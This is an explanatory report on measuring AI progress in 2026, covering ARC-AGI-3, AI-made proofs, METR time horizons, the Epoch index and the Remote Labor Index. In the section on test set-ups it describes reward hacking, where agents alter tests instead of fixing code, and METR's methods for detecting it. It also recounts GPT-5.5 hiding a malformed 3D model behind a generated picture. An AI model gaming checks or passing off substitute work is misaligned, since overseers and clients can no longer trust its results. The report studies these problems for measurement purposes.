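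The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is weaker than it sounds, because a game qualified if at least two of about ten people finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one game that two of 12 people finished. People were much cheaper, though, earning about $13 per game attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 seem to refute the claim that these models can't learn the rules of an unfamiliar world from a little experience. They don't show that the models are efficient by Chollet's full definition, because the score counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between moves or the enormous amount of training beforehand. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize says beating them is not proof of AGI.

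Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. The foundation is still designing such tasks and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. But models took about five years to pass 85% on the first test, at most 15 months on the second and about six months on the third. These times are better evidence of progress toward the criterion than a new test's initial scores, which are low because its designers choose tasks that current models fail.

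### What AI-made mathematics shows

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, yet did badly at the simple puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Its score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long conversations, so its poor performance was partly due to forgetting. Still, a model can evidently do original mathematics before it is good at ARC-AGI-3.

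Open problems are attractive as a test of novelty because nobody can have put the answer in the training data. The most famous case is the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on September 8, 2026 that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. (The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force.)

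About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about a hundred years of agent time, which is still far too little to find a long proof by brute force. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible routes, so the agents must have had some way to judge which ones were promising.

The source of that guidance is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months couldn't have influenced the model. If Buckmaster is right, the proof shows that agents can carry out a very difficult plan, but is weaker evidence that they can invent one. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge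 published a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, but their collaboration doesn't show what the AI would have found alone.

Google DeepMind has documented the method behind an earlier result much better. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe a system that improves programs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and another program that scores its results.
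2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and suggests changes to the code.
3. The system runs each new version and scores it.
4. It stores the good ones, which go into later prompts.

One target was multiplying two four-by-four grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve improved the code of a numerical search, which then found a method for complex numbers that takes 48.

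The system used a model to propose changes to a program that might help. The result was new, and at least some of the code changes were inventive. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the system only had to raise the score. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank involved less novelty. An elliptic curve is a type of cubic equation, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). They did not answer the deeper question of whether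 ranks have any limit.

AI has produced new results in mathematics, some of them extraordinary, but the elliptic curves show that a record can be broken without a new idea. A new idea is harder to define, because human proofs also recombine older methods. One reasonable test is whether mathematicians go on to use a concept from the proof for other problems, which may take years to find out.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten calls the kind of leap that critics have in mind "hyperpolation", meaning the extension of a pattern in a new direction rather than to new points along the existing one. The commenter thinks language models are systematically bad at this and that scaling won't help. Another commenter replies that people are bad at it too, so a model's weakness there doesn't show that it lacks something people have.

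ARC Prize's organisers think the Navier–Stokes proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge produced with Claude, show that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC-AGI-4 will target what they call the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The proofs already refute the claim that these methods can only repeat what people have written, but they are weaker evidence about fields in which nobody can check an answer.

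### The model that never learns its job

A new employee is often useless in the first week but valuable after a year. A deployed model's parameters are normally frozen, so it retains new information only in its conversation or its files. Continual learning means continuing to learn from experience without losing old skills. Engineers have three main substitutes for it.

The simplest way for a model to learn on the job is from a long context. For its 2024 Gemini 1.5 report, Google put a grammar book, a dictionary and some example sentences of Kalamang into the prompt. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Gemini then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it was clearly worse in the other direction. This is real learning, but it lasts only as long as the materials stay in the prompt.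 Long contexts also make models less reliable, as the office tasks in LOCA-bench showed.

Agents can also learn by taking notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, ruled-out ideas and reusable scripts. With no training on the test games, the system scored 75.6% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card. This shows that an agent can learn how a small environment works without changing its parameters. But people finish these games in about eight minutes, so the score is weak evidence of whether notes could replace a year of experience.

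Retraining changes the model itself, unlike adding information to its context or notes. A network trained on new material tends to lose older skills (catastrophic forgetting), so engineers usually mix in old material. Models can also have trouble using the new facts. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which models were trained on invented facts, such as that a certain person composed a certain piece. When asked who composed the piece, the models almost never gave the right name, although they could answer easily when the fact was in the prompt. These were 2023 models, and training on rephrased versions of each fact can help, but the result suggests why companies rely so much on context and notes.

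Readers at Astral Codex Ten disagree about whether learning on the job requires a breakthrough. One defends an argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that a system trained to imitate can't become a true continual learner through the usual later training. Another thinks the obstacle is mostly economic because each customer would need its own copy of the model. That copy would have to start learning again whenever the company released a better model, which now happens every few months.

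The economic explanation accounts for why companies haven't tried harder, but it doesn't show that they would succeed if they did. A third reader points out that a learner that needed a hundred times as many examples as a person would not be much use. If a new colleague needs five to ten demonstrations of a task, the learner would need 500 to 1,000.

### How much data do people need?

A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on little text. Chinchilla trained on roughly a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many, and later models have used more. Part of the gap exists because developers want a model that knows law, chemistry and forty languages. Learning a language takes much less text than learning everything people have written in it. In the 2023 competition, the best model trained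 on 100 million words outscored models trained on trillions of words, in tests that mostly covered grammar and comprehension.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, estimates that a four-year-old has received about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as a language model trained on ten trillion tokens. He arrives at this figure by assuming 16,000 waking hours and two million nerve fibres from the eyes, each carrying ten bytes a second. By this count, people don't learn from less data than language models do. But much of what the eyes deliver is repetition, and blind children learn to talk and reason without it, so the comparison probably overstates how much data people need.

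Small models trained on little data can do surprisingly well on puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles in an hour and a half. It got 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. There is clearly room to improve efficiency, but nobody has shown that a method that works on a thousand puzzles can replace pretraining.

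Training a model takes far more data than a person needs to learn, at least for text. Once trained, however, the best models need less data than people to learn something new on ARC-AGI-3. For a company that wants to automate a job, the amount of data needed after training matters more, provided that the model can keep what it learns.

### Is an ingredient missing?

LeCun thinks that predicting tokens is the wrong foundation. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn an internal model of the world and use it to plan. They would predict abstract features of what happens next and ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. GPT-6 Astra worked out the mechanics of new games and planned with them, which counts against the view that language models can't learn world models. The result has less bearing on LeCun's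 favourite examples, such as clearing a dinner table, because grid games leave out most of what makes the physical world hard to predict.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the missing part is symbolic structure. According to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he holds that learning from data alone has fundamental limits, and that robust AI has to combine learned representations with rules that apply systematically to new combinations. Case and Danger offer some support in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, which has no neural network, searches for short programs that explain a puzzle. It solves 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 competition, it reached 31.5% on the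 competition leaderboard.

That was a good result for the price, but systems built on language models soon did much better. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24% a year earlier. Marcus can point out that many of these systems write and run programs, which are as symbolic as anything Newell and Simon built. But the network writes the programs itself, so although symbols may well be necessary, people no longer seem to have to build them in.

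Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, makes a version of the objection that is harder to rebut with test scores. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a more talented student who practises for 100. He also noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever expects progress to continue, but he thinks the field is returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers.

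Many researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report published that March, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and most of the results in this section came after the survey.

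The wording of the question matters even more, because "current approaches" might mean pretraining larger models or everything that companies now do, including reinforcement learning and agents that use files. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon if companies keep finding new ideas. That is roughly what happened with ARC-AGI-1, where pretraining failed for years until reasoning models succeeded.

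A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues, optimistically, that if scaling stops producing gains, the largest companies will all turn their researchers to finding a new method at once. They might find one quickly, but a forecaster can't use a scaling curve to predict when, and one who relies on this argument is no longer extrapolating a measured trend.

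## Capability trends over time

Two graphs have become popular summaries of overall AI progress. One shows METR's time horizons, which rate an agent by how long the tasks it can complete take a skilled person. The other shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. Time horizons rise at an increasing rate, while the ECI rises in nearly a straight line with one bend in 2024. The graphs cover much the same models, so much of the difference must come from how they measure progress.

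### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps.

1. METR pays experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
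2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the agent's results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at each of four task lengths:

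| Human time | Attempts that succeeded | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 40% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 12% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 0.96, so the agent has a two-hour horizon even though it never attempted a two-hour task. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 28 minutes.

### What a time horizon does not mean

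The two hours in a two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

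METR's human completion times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who knew the code would often be faster. Each task must also be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original study, listed more limits in a January post (METR, 2026). Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a mouse, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Some work is only worth handing over if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the invented curve above, the 98% horizon is also about two minutes, but that figure is unreliable because it comes from the far end of a curve fitted to much harder tasks. Kwa thinks that measuring a 99% horizon properly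 would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost all free of errors.

### The trend and its revisions

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR has since changed its task set twice. *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1; January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (TH2; Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

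| Published | Models | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 (TH1.1) | since 2023 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 (TH1.1) | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 (TH2) | recent frontier models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

Part of the fall in doubling time from seven months to 131 days comes from a change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 165 days for models since 2023. Switching to the new tasks cut the 165 days to 131, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

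The TH2 figure, which The Information reported and Faisal (2026) repeats in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, is about 110 days. That lies between the two TH1.1 figures, so it gives no sign that the trend sped up again during 2026. (The update also found models weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).)

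Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
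| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows predate March 2026, when METR removed a penalty term that had made its curves too shallow. This correction lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The interval's upper end is more than twice as long as any task in the suite.

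In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 was halfway to her median within weeks. By November, according to Faisal's account, GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week. The TH2 tasks are different, so this result isn't directly comparable with her forecast, but Cotra, an experienced forecaster, still seems to have guessed too low, even after extending the trend and rounding up.

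### Running out of long tasks

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered for most of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could have raised its model's time horizon by training on similar problems, even by accident.

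In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that they had made about as few tasks as they could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are expensive. Long tasks cost even more, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

The shortage of long tasks became acute in 2026. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If an agent passes nearly every task, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

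### How far can one horizon move?

Alexander Barry of METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon under other reasonable assumptions. The published figure was 11 hours 59 minutes.

| Change to the analysis | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Use the same β for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
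| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The first row is odd, because a model that does better on easy tasks should not get a shorter horizon. This happens because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of them, only a shallower curve can fit those failures, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Using the same slope, β, for every model reduces this problem. It also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the other methods Barry tried, so about eight hours may be a better estimate than twelve.

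The public tasks made a difference because Opus 4.6 did extremely well on a few that involve optimising code. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry thinks the model may simply be good at this kind of work, in which case the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter.

Errors in human times are probably the largest of these problems. Barry estimates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the best models' horizons. But METR also ignores failed human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. These two errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger.

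The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why this relationship should hold for tasks longer than a day.

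### Test set-ups and cheating

When METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the widely used Inspect, it ran five models on the old tasks in both.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

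GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria than in Inspect, probably because Vivaria's scaffold suited them. This also affects the trend. Between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled every 113 days in Vivaria and every 102 days in Inspect. But when METR ran three models on the TH1.1 tasks in both programs, the results were almost identical. Changing from one competent set-up to another seems to alter the trend by perhaps a tenth, much less than changing the tasks did.

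Agents can also pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing the code. This is called reward hacking. METR searches the logs for signs of it using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and change the scores where necessary. TH1.1 also dropped or repaired tasks that were easy to hack. Undetected hacks make a horizon look too long, and they distort the trend if newer models are better at hiding them.

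### METR's defence of the slope

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), is among those who have criticized the method. Nguyen and Fithian note that many of these critiques concern whether the tasks resemble real work and whether human time means the same thing across tasks.

Kwa concedes much of this. METR put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, and he says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. But he defends the slope of the trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. If every estimate of how long the tasks take humans were twice too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. A forecast of when agents reach a given length would then be one doubling time too early.

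This is a good answer to errors that affect all tasks alike. ErnestScribbler's checks support it. A systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

Errors that grow with task length could distort METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing. Kwa reports a colleague's point that most of the long tasks have no measured human completion times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled roughly every 97 days. If the long tasks really take half as long as METR thinks and the short ones are right, the doubling time would be 134 days. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and mean that real progress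 has been faster than the graph shows. The public data can't test this.

The evidence for rapid exponential growth on this kind of task is strong. Most reasonable analyses put the doubling time between three and seven months, but the data are not precise enough to distinguish three months from five.

### The bend in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year after. Epoch compared the ECI with METR's time horizon and found that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, the time horizon doubled every 10 months before reasoning models and every 4.3 months after. The second figure is close to METR's own, but the agreement is not independent evidence because the conversion is based partly on METR's measure.

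Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent acceleration was real. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. It then added another data point and repeated the process.

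Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the first three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A single straight line worked best for WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in slope.

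Several curves that keep getting steeper, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The data up to April 2026 therefore show that progress sped up, but not whether it did so once or is still accelerating. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on maths and programming, where reinforcement learning works best.

### Did each company speed up once?

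A frontier trend follows whichever company has the best model at the time, so it can hide trends within individual companies. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This acceleration seems to have come about a year after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

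One explanation is that each company speeds up once, when it learns to use reinforcement learning and long reasoning well, and that this happened at different times. The industry's trend could then stay steep for years as companies caught up one after another, and would flatten once all of them had made this gain. This would explain why the public ECI trend didn't get steeper in 2026 even though Anthropic sped up. Anthropic's rate before October 2025 is also measured from March 2024, before it had any reasoning models, which lowers that rate and makes the change look bigger.

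According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR leans towards a different explanation, that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the increase in Anthropic's speed of progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz also reports METR's broader estimate that this speed has roughly doubled, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes notes that METR had no decisive evidence for the cause. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

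OpenAI's loss fell much faster in 2026, which fits poorly with the idea of a single speed-up, though the capability indices haven't shown a similar acceleration. The next year should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic's gain was a one-off, its new pace should hold steady or slow. If AI progress is speeding up further AI research, the pace should keep increasing, and other companies with similar models should see the same increase.

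### Is "exponential" a fact about the ruler?

Gregory Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection to both graphs in *General capability*. To say that progress is steady or accelerating, you need a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property.

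The choice of scale matters even for time horizons, although an hour is a fixed unit. After the March correction, Opus 4.5's horizon was 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 719. If capability grew in proportion to minutes, this one version update, which took a few months, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and hardly anyone believes that. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings, which seems far more ordinary.

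Lewis also found that a model's time horizon can be closely predicted from the share of METR's tasks it passes, with each gain of about six percentage points corresponding to a doubling of the horizon. If scores rose by six points every four months, the horizon would therefore grow exponentially while the scores grew linearly. He suspects this is because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on the same tasks, but this doesn't mean they were ten times as intelligent.

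Nguyen and Fithian's results support the same conclusion. They calculated an ability score for each model without converting difficulty back into hours. After rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly. METR's exponential graph and the nearly straight ECI graph may therefore show almost the same trend on different vertical scales.

The gaps between models' ECI scores are no more reliable, because they depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes. A straight line capped at the lowest and highest possible benchmark scores fits the data about as well and would produce different gaps.

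Lewis thinks the bend in 2024 could be an artefact too. METR's shortest tasks are single actions that take seconds, while most of its longer ones need many correct steps in a row. If an agent's reliability on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on twenty-step tasks rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models had mastered the short tasks, and METR's scores do bend at about 25%, where the short tasks run out. A similar problem could explain why the ECI bends at the same time. Many of the benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test maths, code and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if progress really had sped up while the tests also became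 more sensitive.

Smoothly rescaling an axis can straighten a gentle curve but can't remove a sudden bend, so the bend in the capability trend must come either from the models or from an abrupt change in the tests at a particular score. A change in the tests would affect every company's models when they reached that score, whatever the date and however they were trained. A real speed-up should instead follow each company's switch to reasoning models, whatever its models scored at the time.

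The objection doesn't undermine the ranking of models, since nobody doubts that Opus 4.6 is better at software than GPT-4. Nor does it undermine statements about particular tasks. METR's claim that agents now manage jobs that take people many hours, whereas three years ago they managed jobs that take a few minutes, doesn't require a scale of intelligence. METR also observed the exponential growth of these time horizons in hours rather than assuming it, because it doesn't use release dates to fit them. But the objection does undermine the inference from that growth to "AI is becoming exponentially more capable", as well as any claim that one model was twice as big a leap as another.

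Forecasters can avoid much of the trouble by predicting time horizons in hours rather than capability, but they still have to choose between linear and exponential growth. If the horizon rises from 3 hours to 12 in a year, linear growth gives 21 hours a year later and exponential growth gives 48. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better, and most horizons measured since then have been above that trend. This is a sound reason to prefer the exponential forecast for software tasks over the next year or two, but a much weaker one for tasks that take people months, because no version of the task suite had included such tasks when METR fitted the trend.

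## From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's original tasks came with clear instructions and a program that scored the result. Most paid work has neither. Clients change their minds, colleagues have to approve the work, and it can take a year to find out whether an idea was any good. If agents improved only on tasks like METR's, their measured time horizons could grow for years without much changing in an ordinary office.

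### Freelance projects

The broadest test of paid work is the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how they built it.

1. They hired 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of work these people had already done, for an average of $41 each. A few dozen more projects came from elsewhere.
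2. They removed unsuitable projects, which left 240. Each consists of a written brief, the files the professional worked from and the finished product.
3. An agent receives the brief and the files and makes its own version.
4. Three people compare this with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate.

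One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute cartoon advertising a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

The 2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Those for the newest models come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scale runs the human judging for the index's own results.

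| Date | Published by | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The index's makers | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | The index's makers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | The index's makers | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | The index's makers | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | The index's makers | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
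| November 2026 | Anthropic | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

(The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%.)

The first agents performed very badly. Manus succeeded on about six projects, mostly low-paying ones, and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Across all the agents, evaluators rated 46% of the work poor and 36% incomplete. One common failure was delivering a video that was far too short, such as eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

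Better scaffolds explain part of the rise. By July the testers were running each model in its own company's coding agent, with a mouse, a keyboard and more than 30 professional programs. A project could take up to 24 hours, and a second agent played a demanding client who sent the work back for revision. The testers capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. But the models have clearly improved a lot too. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got different scores under the same cap, and Fable 5.2's score is about double those of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

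A score of 41.3% is hard to interpret because each project has only one human version, so the index can't show how often a second freelancer would match the first. Two equally good designers would each lose to the other some of the time, so human parity is somewhere below 100%. Still, a client who uses an agent that fails on most projects has to inspect everything it sends.

An AI can't yet do that inspection. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and make a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was a malformed lump, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to catch this, and today's agents are bad at using 3D software.

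Epoch AI warned that the acceleration it found in maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, might not extend to other work. No program can reliably mark an animated advert, yet the best score on the index rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. People can still mark such work quickly, though, and the evaluators took about 11 minutes on average.

Time horizons measured on software tasks don't carry over to these projects. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon for software tasks at about 12 hours, but the same model succeeded only 4.2% of the time on the index, where the median project takes 11.5 hours. The July models also did no worse on longer projects. An agent may fail to transcribe a piece of music that a professional can transcribe quickly, yet finish in minutes digital art that would take a professional hours. A forecast that agents will soon handle month-long tasks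 therefore applies to software, and extending it to architecture requires separate evidence.

### Are programmers getting more done?

Agents are strongest at software, so real gains should show up there first. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards still thought it had made them about 20% faster.

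The slowdown is out of date, since it concerns models that are almost two years old. The mistaken impressions are still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a February update in which newer models seemed to speed developers up materially. But METR no longer trusts the method, because some developers refused to take part or held back particular tasks. They expected AI to help and didn't want to risk having to work without it. For example, if AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and make no difference to the rest, and she withholds those five, the trial will show no benefit.

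Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on each job an unreliable measure of productivity. A developer who used to finish a job in two hours might now do three at once in three hours. Each job takes 50% longer, but she finishes all three in half the time they used to take.

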